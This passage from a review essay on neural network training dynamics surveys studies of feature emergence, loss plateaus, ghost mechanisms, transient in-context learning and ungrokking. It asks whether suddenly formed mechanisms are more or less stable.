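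Removing a few tens of these features from Pythia-160M was enough to disrupt its performance on three tasks, including induction and subject-verb agreement.

### A statistical phase before feature learning

The loss falls fastest at the start of training, before most emergent features have begun to form. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model spends this period learning simple statistics, namely how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase.

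To test this, they compared each model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens in a sample of 10 million tokens. The differences quickly became small in both models. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies alone. For example, if a language had four tokens with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the lowest average loss a model could reach without using earlier tokens would be 1.21.

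They also estimated how many dimensions of the activations the features take up:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j \left(\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j\right)^2}$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length one. Two perpendicular features of equal length have a value of 1 each, while two that point the same way have 0.5 each because they share a dimension. The total first fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues interpret this as initialization features being squeezed together to make room for emergent ones.

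There is strong evidence that models learn simple statistics first, but weaker evidence that few features form during that time. A crosscoder is designed to find features that are inactive on most tokens, so it may miss early changes if they involve activity spread across many directions. In that case, the boundary between the phases would partly reflect what the method can detect.

### The local learning coefficient

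A crosscoder tracks individual features, but researchers can also look for changes in a network as a whole. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the local learning coefficient, a measure that is lower when the weights can move more freely without raising the loss much.

For a network at a minimum of the loss, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks approximately as

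$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is another property of the minimum, equal to 1 in the following examples. Each has two weights.

| Loss near the minimum | Coefficient $\lambda$ | Volume left when $\epsilon$ is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 1% |
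| $w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 10% |
| $w_1^4$ | 1/4 | 32% |

In the second row, $w_2$ has no effect on the loss, so the coefficient is halved. The third row has the same number of free weights as the second, but the loss is flatter in the remaining direction. The coefficient distinguishes these two cases, which counting free directions wouldn't do.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues started from a checkpoint and moved the weights around it at random, while pulling them towards lower loss and back towards the starting point. The estimate is proportional to the average increase in loss relative to the checkpoint. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the average increase is small and the estimate is low.

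The reason for expecting this number to change in stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ training examples, each region of possible weights has a cost of approximately

$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at the region's minimum. The region with the lowest cost is the most probable. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 20, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The less accurate region has the lower cost until there are about 9,100 examples, after which the more accurate one does. The preferred solution therefore changes abruptly with the amount of data, as in Lavie and colleagues' theory of copy heads, so the formula suggests an analogy with training but doesn't predict its course.

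### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs of $x$ and $y$ that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the network had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The researchers divided training into stages wherever the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

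| Network | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learned which tokens tend to follow which |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use position |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
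| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became worse at handling unusually large inputs |

Both networks also had a final stage in which the researchers found no significant change. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages.

Like Pythia, the language model learned simple statistics first, and its previous-token heads began to form before its induction heads. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions between steps 900 and 6,500, before the model's in-context learning measurably changed. This is further evidence that parts of the circuit develop before the ability to learn in context does.

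A stage can be gradual. If the induction heads formed steadily between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the relative width would be about 0.53, which is only moderately sudden. The last regression stage in the table took 194,000 steps. The researchers also looked for level stretches on a logarithmic time axis, which makes slow changes late in training look steeper, so they can count as separate stages. For example, a rise of 1 unit per 10,000 steps has a slope of 0.1 on that axis at step 1,000 but 10 at step 100,000.

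The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and again in the two regression stages after step 40,000. A fall suggests the network is becoming simpler. In the regression network, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero at the same time, so the output depended on only a few directions. The fall in the language model is harder to explain. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the saddle-to-saddle account doesn't predict such falls, because it describes networks that learn increasingly complex solutions. The cleanup phase of grokking is a closer parallel.

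Unlike most progress measures, the coefficient doesn't require researchers to know how a network solves its task, so it can detect changes that nobody was looking for. But it's hard to recognize that the curve has levelled off until it starts to move again, so researchers can't yet use the coefficient to predict transitions. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one, though Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates.

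The experiments show only that this property of the loss and the model's development change together, although the title says that the property "drives" development. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. Researchers could test it by holding the induction heads at their untrained state and checking whether the corresponding stages disappear from the curve.

### Recurrent networks settle from the bottom up

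A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a set of activations, its hidden state, after each one. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained LSTMs, a recurrent design that was common in language modelling before transformers, on two collections of English text, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end of training. The lower layers approached their final form first, as they do in convolutional networks.

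The method was a version of SVCCA that averages the correlations across directions, weighting each by the share of the layer's output that its direction accounts for. Suppose one direction has a correlation of 0.9 and accounts for 80% of the output, and another has a correlation of 0.1 and accounts for 20%. The plain average is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.74.

Morcos and colleagues introduced the weights because many directions kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. The directions that settled early tended to remain stable while the others kept drifting, which suggests that the network didn't need the others. Without the weights, the pattern in a deeper LSTM changed noticeably. In the shallower networks, two simpler measures of distance also showed the lower layers settling first, though less clearly.

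This finding extends the order of learning to another architecture, but not the claim that simple features form gradually.

### Sudden learning without a bifurcation

Recurrent networks also have long plateaus followed by sharp improvements, especially on tasks that require memory. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) showed that a sharp improvement can happen without a bifurcation, where changes to the weights during training give the hidden state a new resting point. A bifurcation would be a natural explanation because the network could use the new resting point to store information.

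A ghost is a place where the hidden state slows down almost to a stop but keeps moving. The simplest example is

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = r + \kappa^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the hidden state, $r$ is a weight that training adjusts, and $t$ is time within a single run of the network, not training time. If $r$ is negative, there are two resting points, and a state that starts at zero settles at $-\sqrt{-r}$. As $r$ rises to zero, the two points merge, and when it becomes positive they disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. But if $r$ is only slightly positive, the state still moves very slowly near zero, as if a resting point were there. A state that starts at zero takes $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$ to escape, which is about 16 if $r$ is 0.01 and about 157 if $r$ is 0.0001.

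A network can use this delay as a timer. Dinc and colleagues trained the one-weight system to output 0 until time $T$ and 1 from then until $2T$. The solution is to choose $r$ so that the state escapes at time $T$. If it escapes too early, the loss and its slope are

$$L = T - \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt{r}}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dr} = \frac{\pi}{4\,r^{3/2}}$$

The slope becomes much steeper as $r$ falls. In one experiment, $T$ was 100 and $r$ started at ten times the correct value, so the slope was about 32 times as steep at the solution as at the start. According to these equations, the first 10% of the fall in loss takes about 63% of the training time, and the last half takes about 2%. The relative width is 0.38. The simulated loss dropped abruptly around step 1,500, as the equations predict. The weight was positive throughout, so there was no bifurcation.

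The loss is flat at first because the state escapes so quickly that a small change in $r$ barely alters the delay. This cause also differs from the one in the saddle-to-saddle account, since there is only one weight and so no small weights multiply each other.

Dinc and colleagues found the same behaviour in a recurrent network of 100 neurons, with connections restricted so that a single number described its state. The loss dropped sharply as a ghost formed, and the state had exactly one resting point after every round of training. When they raised the learning rate, a bifurcation did occur, but the output then never switched on, the gradient was almost zero, and learning stopped. In the one-weight system, the highest learning rate that avoids this failure is proportional to $T^{-5}$, so doubling the delay $T$ makes it 32 times smaller.

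Other memory tasks produced bifurcations as well as ghosts. One task required remembering which of two cues had appeared and responding after a delay. A network whose state could be described by two numbers learned this in two jumps. The first was a bifurcation that created a separate resting point for each response, and the second added ghosts that delayed the response. In a network with unrestricted connections, two new resting points also appeared during the main drop in loss, but a ghost appeared only later, while the loss was falling gradually.

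The experiments therefore show that sudden learning can occur without a bifurcation, but not that bifurcations are unusual when learning is sudden. The restrictions on the connections also made learning more abrupt. On the timer task, networks with fewer restrictions learned faster, and their loss fell less sharply.

### A bifurcation theory of feature emergence

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes that one kind of bifurcation marks the emergence of structure in many networks. The theory concerns a probe that groups a network's activations into clusters without affecting the network. The probe has several cluster centres and a precision $\beta$, which is high when it assumes narrow clusters. At low precision, one broad cluster fits the activations best, so all the centres stay together. They begin to separate when the precision exceeds

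$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\text{largest variance of the activations in any direction}}$$

If the largest variance is 4, for example, the threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to clusters with a standard deviation of 2. Near the threshold, ignoring noise, the distance $\varepsilon$ between the centres follows $d\varepsilon/dt = (\beta-\beta_c)\varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon^3$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This has the same form as the bifurcation equation $dx/dt = rx - x^3$.

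Yang tested the theory on several kinds of network.

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder trained on activations from Pythia-160M | Crossed the threshold early in the autoencoder's training |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained without labels on CIFAR-10 | Was already above the threshold before training |
| The same kind of network on CIFAR-100 | With one training method, $\beta/\beta_c$ peaked around epoch 35, then fell |
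| One-layer transformer learning modular addition | Crossed the threshold within 60 steps and grokked much later, if at all |
| Convolutional network trained to recognize how images had been rotated | Showed only a weak relationship between $\beta/\beta_c$ and clustering, as predicted |

The modular addition runs provide the clearest test. All 15 runs in the main comparison crossed the threshold between steps 34 and 60. Networks learning addition modulo 97 then grokked after about 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1, and after about 147,000 with a weight decay of 0.1. Three runs without weight decay also crossed the threshold but never grokked.

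Yang interprets the crossing as the point at which a network becomes able to grok. But the crossing comes at about the same time whether a network groks early, late or never, so it can't be used alone to tell that grokking is near. The runs without weight decay also lasted only 50,000 steps, which is too short to rule out grokking, since networks with a weight decay of 0.2 took about 88,000 steps to grok.

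A more basic problem is that the bifurcation happens in the probe, so it doesn't show that the network itself changed abruptly. Even if the network's activations spread out smoothly, the probe's centres will separate at a definite threshold.

The test on Pythia doesn't show how features form during pre-training either, because the language model was fixed at a single checkpoint and only the autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of that checkpoint's features, was being trained. To measure how closely each feature matched one part of speech, such as nouns, Yang took the 100 tokens that activated it most strongly and calculated the share that belonged to the most common part of speech. The features that scored in the top tenth after 1,000 of 20,000 training steps went on to average 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 expected by chance. A feature's early state therefore partly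 determines how interpretable it becomes, which is the "lottery" in the paper's title.

The published values change more gradually than the sharp transition Yang describes. The correlation between the features' early and final scores was 0.06 at step 178, 0.41 at step 1,000, 0.49 at step 2,154 and 0.88 at step 10,000. It must reach 1 at the final step, where the final scores are compared with themselves. The transition therefore has a relative width of more than 4, although the rise begins quickly and would look steep on a logarithmic axis.

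### Chess and other kinds of network

Game-playing networks may also change abruptly. As an example of sudden changes inside a network, Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2022 study by McGrath and colleagues of how AlphaZero acquired chess knowledge. Such changes are harder to interpret in AlphaZero because it learned by playing against itself, so its training data changed as it improved. A concept might have developed suddenly because the relevant positions had only just become common.

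Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier experiments in which vision transformers had stepwise loss curves, but these curves don't show which features formed at each step. The experiments on features, stages and ghosts described above give no direct evidence about state-space models, which process sequences with a recurrent state that takes less compute to train, or diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, because none of them used either.

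### Which patterns recur?

The broadest pattern, a plateau followed by a rapid improvement, occurs in several architectures. The evidence for the others is narrower.

| Pattern | Networks in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Plateau, then a rapid drop in loss | Transformers, recurrent networks, small fully connected and convolutional networks |
| Lower layers settle first | Convolutional networks and LSTMs |
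| Simple statistics come before the use of context | Pythia and several small transformers |
| Previous-token mechanisms come before induction | Pythia-6.9B and a small language model |
| The local learning coefficient falls during training | Two small transformers |
| Initialization features dip and recover | Two Pythia models |
| Ghosts form during sudden learning | Recurrent networks |

The plateaus have different causes. Products of small weights can explain those in linear networks, but the one-weight timer has a plateau without any such product. A sudden drop in loss in a new architecture therefore doesn't by itself show which explanation applies.

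The agreement between the two Pythia models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were designed to be trained in much the same way. The dip around step 128 could depend on something they share, such as the learning-rate schedule. The public checkpoints of OLMo 1B can't show whether it does, because the first comes after 2 billion tokens and Pythia reaches step 128 after about 0.27 billion. A better test would be to train a language model, even a small one, with a different schedule and save it every few steps at the start.

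## Is a mechanism that appeared suddenly more or less stable?

How suddenly a mechanism appeared is a poor predictor of how long it will last. In-context learning can appear abruptly and then fade as training continues, but in some experiments a small change to the training data makes it last. Stability depends more on whether the model still needs the mechanism to fit the data, how large the mechanism's weights have to be, and whether another mechanism can do the same job.

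The four senses of stability need different experiments.

| Sense of stability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Persistence under further training | Continue training on the same data |
| Recurrence across seeds | Train again from other random seeds |
| Survival of a change in data | Change the data and continue training |
| Resistance to damage | Remove or disturb components and measure what still works |

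### The argument for a link

The Bau Lab doesn't explain why suddenness should affect stability, but the theory of plateaus suggests a reason. On a plateau, the network is near a saddle, and a jump means it has escaped to a region of lower loss. Going back would raise the loss, so gradient descent should keep it there. If there is one steep way out of the saddle, most runs should take it, so the mechanism should recur across seeds.

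Each step has a weakness. A jump doesn't have to begin at a saddle made by small weights, since the one-weight timer learned abruptly without such a saddle. A jump may also end near another saddle, as in saddle-to-saddle learning, where the network eventually leaves every plateau except the last.

Even if the network reaches a true minimum, the minimum's hold on it depends on the shape of the loss there, not on the route. Take the network that multiplies its input by two equal weights, whose product should reach $s$. If something pushes the product slightly away from $s$, the error $\delta$ shrinks as

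$$\tau\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx -2s\,\delta$$

The product's starting value doesn't appear in this equation, so products that start at 0.001 and 0.000001 recover from a small disturbance at the same rate, even though their relative widths are 0.64 and 0.32. The error of a single weight, which learns without a plateau, shrinks as $\tau\, d\delta/dt = -\delta$. The product recovers twice as fast as the single weight if $s$ is 1, but half as fast if $s$ is 0.25.

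The claim about seeds is also doubtful, because training can leave a saddle in several directions. The order of the jumps varied in Baherwani and colleagues' parity experiments, which is consistent with this.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers for much longer than earlier researchers had, to test whether in-context learning persisted. The transformers saw eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a ninth image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from a matching example or remember it. To test for copying, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1 at random, which made the remembered labels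 useless.

In a 12-layer network, accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then gradually declined, while the training loss kept falling and the network slowly got better at labelling from memory. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent.

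Adding layers didn't prevent in-context learning from declining, but increasing the number of characters slowed the decline. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed both the peak and the decline, but making the frequencies extremely uneven prevented in-context learning from appearing at all. A penalty on large weights was the most effective remedy, and at suitable strengths it eliminated the decline throughout training.

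They suspected that the two strategies were competing for space in the network, because in-context learning declined more slowly in wider networks. To test whether width might instead have made in-context learning easier, they also trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Greater width consistently helped with memory but not with in-context learning, which supports the competition explanation.

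These results show that a network can lose an ability even while its training loss is falling. The researchers didn't test large language models, so the results don't show that those models lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues suggest that the many rare words and very uneven word frequencies in language may explain why nobody had reported such a loss in large models.

### How two strategies share a circuit

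The fading is easier to analyse in a smaller network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in a two-layer transformer with only attention layers. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third image to label.

The strategy that eventually dominated combined memory and context. The network had learned which label belonged to each character, but it could output that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the sequence, whether or not it was beside the right image. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

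Swapping the two labels showed which strategy the network was using, because in-context learning would then give one answer and CIWL the other. In-context learning dominated at first. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then CIWL took over.

Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which attended to a label and copied it. The first-layer heads attended to the previous position during in-context learning, as in an ordinary induction circuit, but to their own position under CIWL.

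Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. After the initial transition, replacing a checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed the model's behaviour. But when they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from each successive checkpoint, the behaviour stopped changing. So the induction heads in the second layer persisted, although the strategy they were first used for disappeared.

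Sharing these heads also helped in-context learning to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, but one given the second layer of a finished CIWL network learned quickly. Second layers from networks trained only on CIWL data helped if the researchers took them after about 10 million to 32 million sequences, but not later, when CIWL had developed too far.

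"Coopetition" refers to this combination of cooperation and competition. A simple model reproduces it. Writing $E_1$ for the error of in-context learning and $E_2$ for the error of CIWL, its loss is

$$L = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The vectors $a$ and $d$ represent the two possible roles of the first layer, and two shared vectors, on which both errors also depend, represent the second layer. The last term penalizes the network for having both roles at once. In the simulations, $a$ had 20 numbers and $d$ had 160, which made CIWL slower to learn.

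The constant $\mu$ gives CIWL its long-term advantage. When $\mu$ is 0.1, for example, the first term is still 0.1 if in-context learning is perfect and the error of CIWL is 1. The term reaches zero only when CIWL is perfect. In-context learning therefore forms first, and CIWL later replaces it. If $\mu$ is zero, either strategy can bring the first term to zero, and in-context learning remains permanently because it is faster.

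This suggested that in-context learning would last if its disadvantage were removed. In the original data, the matching example and the image to label were different drawings of the same character. The researchers made them identical to make matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. The 12-layer result is weaker evidence, because in-context learning hadn't completely faded in the comparison run either.

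A slowly learned strategy replaced the quickly learned one on the original data but not on the altered data, so the speed of learning alone can't determine which strategy lasts.

### When heads change but the algorithm stays

Different components of a language model can also take over a mechanism during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Ann handed the book to" with "Tom".

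At the end of training, the circuit for this task worked in three steps.

1. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

In Pythia-160M, one attention head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A head that helped predict the next item in a series, such as the days of the week, lost this function late in training just as a different head strengthened. Performance on the tasks barely suffered.

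To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected kind of head. They disabled those heads, then compared the effect with the effect of disabling everything that could influence the step. If the first intervention lowers the score by 3 points and the second by 5, the expected heads account for 60% of the effect. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed function.

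The researchers also compared the circuits' components at different checkpoints. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 40 components each, 30 of them shared, have an overlap of 0.6. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, although the circuit for predicting "he" or "she" changed significantly even late in training.

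This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out, but Tigges and colleagues tested this on only one task, in one family of models. They also couldn't determine whether the heads that disappeared had formed suddenly, because Pythia's checkpoints after step 1,000 are 2.1 billion tokens apart, a large gap for a head that formed at about 4 billion tokens.

### Losing a grokked solution

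The same trained network can keep or lose a mechanism depending on the data it is trained on next, which suggests that survival doesn't depend mainly on how the mechanism formed. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on only part of the table. The network kept its high test accuracy when that part was large enough, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the part was small. They call this loss "ungrokking".

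The network only lost some of its old examples. It received no new ones that contradicted what it had learned. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect from circuit efficiency, which is how strongly a circuit can favour the right answer for a given overall size of weights.

Weight decay favors the addition algorithm over memorization only if there are enough examples. Suppose memorization adds 1 unit to the weight decay penalty for every 100 examples, while the algorithm always adds 15 units. The algorithm then has the smaller penalty only above 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

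The researchers separately measured how large the weights must be for memorization and for the addition algorithm. They trained some networks on random labels, which require memorization, and others on enough correct sums to produce an almost pure addition circuit. For the same strength of output, memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but networks using the algorithm did not. The required weight size varied considerably between seeds, so the critical dataset size also varies.

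The theory also predicts that changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty, because doubling the strength doubles both penalties. As predicted, final test accuracy depended sharply on the amount of remaining data, but hardly at all on the strength of weight decay. Repeating the ungrokking experiment on nine other tasks gave similar results.

When the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network can end training with only partial test accuracy. This happened in at least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that wider networks generalize from fewer examples.

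Ungrokking doesn't show that sudden mechanisms are fragile. In modular addition, the algorithm develops more gradually than the jump in test score suggests. More importantly, networks with the same history kept or lost the algorithm depending only on how much of the addition table they were trained on next.

Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking can occur without weight decay. They also propose that circuit efficiency explains why regularization preserved in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments. This explanation fits the coopetition account, since weight decay could favour in-context learning even while the training loss favours the competing mechanism.

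### Identical set-ups, different outcomes

Research on random seeds gives little evidence that training reliably finds the mechanisms it learns suddenly. In some experiments, networks with the same design and data learn different rules from different random seeds.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. From "The dog that can't bark does run", English forms "Does the dog that can't bark run?" by moving the main auxiliary verb, "does". A simpler but incorrect rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, here "can't". The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, so the researchers tested the networks on sentences for which the rules produce different questions. Scores on this test range from 0% for a network that always uses the simpler rule to 100% for one that always uses the correct rule.

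The researchers trained 50 networks on each of several mixtures of data. All the networks did well on ordinary test sentences. On sentences where the rules give different answers, accuracy settled in some runs but swung back and forth throughout training in others. The researchers measured these swings by the average size of the change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. For example, if accuracy goes from 0% to 80%, then to 20%, then to 90%, the average change is 70 points. Every stable run on these mixtures finished with accuracy close to 0% or 100% on these sentences.

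The outcome depended largely on the training data, which also included statements that the network only had to copy. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "that can't bark" above, all 50 networks failed to learn the correct rule. With such statements, most networks learned it.

The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also affected training. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks memorized particular structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably settled on the correct rule.

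These experiments suggest how a link between timing and stability could arise without one causing the other. Qin and colleagues argue that if the data favour one rule over the other, the network learns it straight away, but if the data support both, the rules compete, which makes training unstable and allows a late switch to the correct rule. A late jump could then be a sign of competition, and so of lower stability.

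Larger differences between seeds can also create apparent jumps with model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, successes and failures.

The share of networks that succeeded mostly grew gradually with size. But if the share rises from 40% to 60%, the most common outcome changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network of each size may therefore see a jump, while another sees a smooth improvement. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

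Similar clusters appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its last attention layer and output layer were reset to random values, and it was then retrained on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some networks scored almost zero because they didn't answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, every network scored around 25% or higher. So did every 1.5-billion-parameter model, even with 10% questions.

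These jumps show that a jump on a plot isn't evidence of reliability. They occur across model sizes, not training time, so they don't show that mechanisms learned abruptly during training are unreliable. Gradual learning doesn't imply unreliability either, since the frequency content of first-layer image filters is much the same across random seeds and plausibly develops gradually.

### Damage while features are forming

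The best evidence about lasting damage comes from image networks that received poor input early in training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. After a set number of epochs, they switched to clear photographs and trained for another 160 epochs.

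A network first trained on blurred images never fully recovered if the blur lasted more than about 40 to 60 epochs. Its final error was up to three times as high as that of a network trained only on clear images. In a separate test, blurring the images for just 40 epochs did the most harm when the blur began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began much later.

Networks recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Training on random noise did lasting harm, but less than training on blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail.

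To look for a cause, the researchers measured how much small changes to the weights would alter the network's output. This measure, based on the Fisher information, rose rapidly early in training and then fell, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell in a similar way. In a network trained on clear images, the measure was highest in the middle layers. Training on blurred images moved the peak to the top layer. Removing the blur early made the middle layers more important again, but removing it after a long period did not.

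Later experiments support the main finding.

- *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern in another convolutional network, ResNet-18. It also reports that starting with only 1,000 images lowers final accuracy, even after 160 epochs on the full dataset. After long initial periods, this did more harm than blurring.
- *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks that process the left and right parts of an image separately before combining them. Longer periods of blur did more harm, and the effect was clearer in deeper networks.

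If early visual features form gradually, these results show that gradually formed features can be very persistent. That persistence is harmful here because the network keeps features that suit the blurred images. But the experiments measured accuracy and the overall importance of layers, not the formation of particular features. The damage probably isn't confined to first-layer edge detectors, since some deep networks can do without trained filters in that layer. The 1,000-image result also shows that a poor start can do lasting harm even when the images aren't blurred.

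Researchers can also test a mechanism's stability by damaging it after it has formed. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The replacement of heads in Pythia suggests that other components can sometimes take over, at least if training continues. Resistance to damage should therefore depend on whether the network has a backup. If either of two heads can do a job alone, the network can lose one and still do the job, whether the heads formed quickly or slowly.

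### What predicts stability better

Three factors explain these results better than suddenness does: continued support in the data, how heavily regularization penalizes the mechanism, and competition from another mechanism. The Qwen models recovered more reliably with more relevant examples. Networks kept the addition algorithm when there were enough sums for regularization to penalize memorization heavily, and in-context learning lasted when the competing mechanism had no advantage.

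A small calculation shows how support and cost can combine. Suppose a share $p$ of the training examples needs a mechanism whose ideal strength is 1, while weight decay of strength $\lambda$ pulls its weights towards zero. If the mechanism's strength is a single weight, its final value is

$$w = \frac{p}{p+\lambda}$$

If the strength is a product of two equal weights, its final value is $1-\lambda/p$ when $p$ is greater than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this gives the following values.

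| Share of examples that need the mechanism | Strength with one weight | Strength with a product of two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 0.33 | 0 |

When too few examples need the mechanism, the product falls to zero, while the single weight only shrinks. Products of small weights also tend to produce plateaus, so mechanisms that appear suddenly might be easier to lose when the data change. The suddenness wouldn't be the cause, however, because larger starting weights would remove the plateau without changing any value in the table.

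A competing mechanism can have the same effect as a smaller share of examples. Once it handles an example well, that example contributes little to the gradient and so does little to maintain the original mechanism against weight decay.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of the studies described here directly compares sudden and gradual mechanisms on any of the four kinds of stability. Such a comparison would have to use closely spaced checkpoints to measure how each mechanism formed, and then measure what happened to it afterward.

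A comparison of sudden and gradual mechanisms would also have to account for age, because late changes tend to have smaller relative widths. If training ends at step 143,000, a mechanism that formed around step 2,000 has had about 141,000 steps in which to disappear, and one that formed around step 100,000 has had only 43,000. The second mechanism could appear more sudden and more persistent just because it formed later. Researchers should therefore compare mechanisms over equal periods after they form, and should also match them for how much they lower the loss.

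Researchers could start with the crosscoder features from Pythia, measuring how quickly each feature formed and whether it was still present a fixed number of steps later. With thousands of features, they could check whether any relationship between speed and persistence remains among features of similar age and importance. They would need more checkpoints from late in training. They would also need a separate measure of feature strength, because the crosscoder's penalty could affect a feature's apparent arrival and disappearance.

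Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, would be a practical way to test whether features survive a change in data. Tigges and colleagues did not study it, though they mention work by Prakash and colleagues on circuits in fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models. Comparing the stability of sudden and gradual mechanisms would also require knowing how those circuits first formed.

A controlled experiment could produce the same mechanism in two ways. For example, researchers could train some networks on a four-bit parity task alone, and others with an intermediate target that shortens the plateau. They would then remove the intermediate target, train both groups on identical data until their circuits matched in strength and weight size, and run the same four tests on both. A consistent difference between the groups would be evidence that how a mechanism emerges affects its stability.
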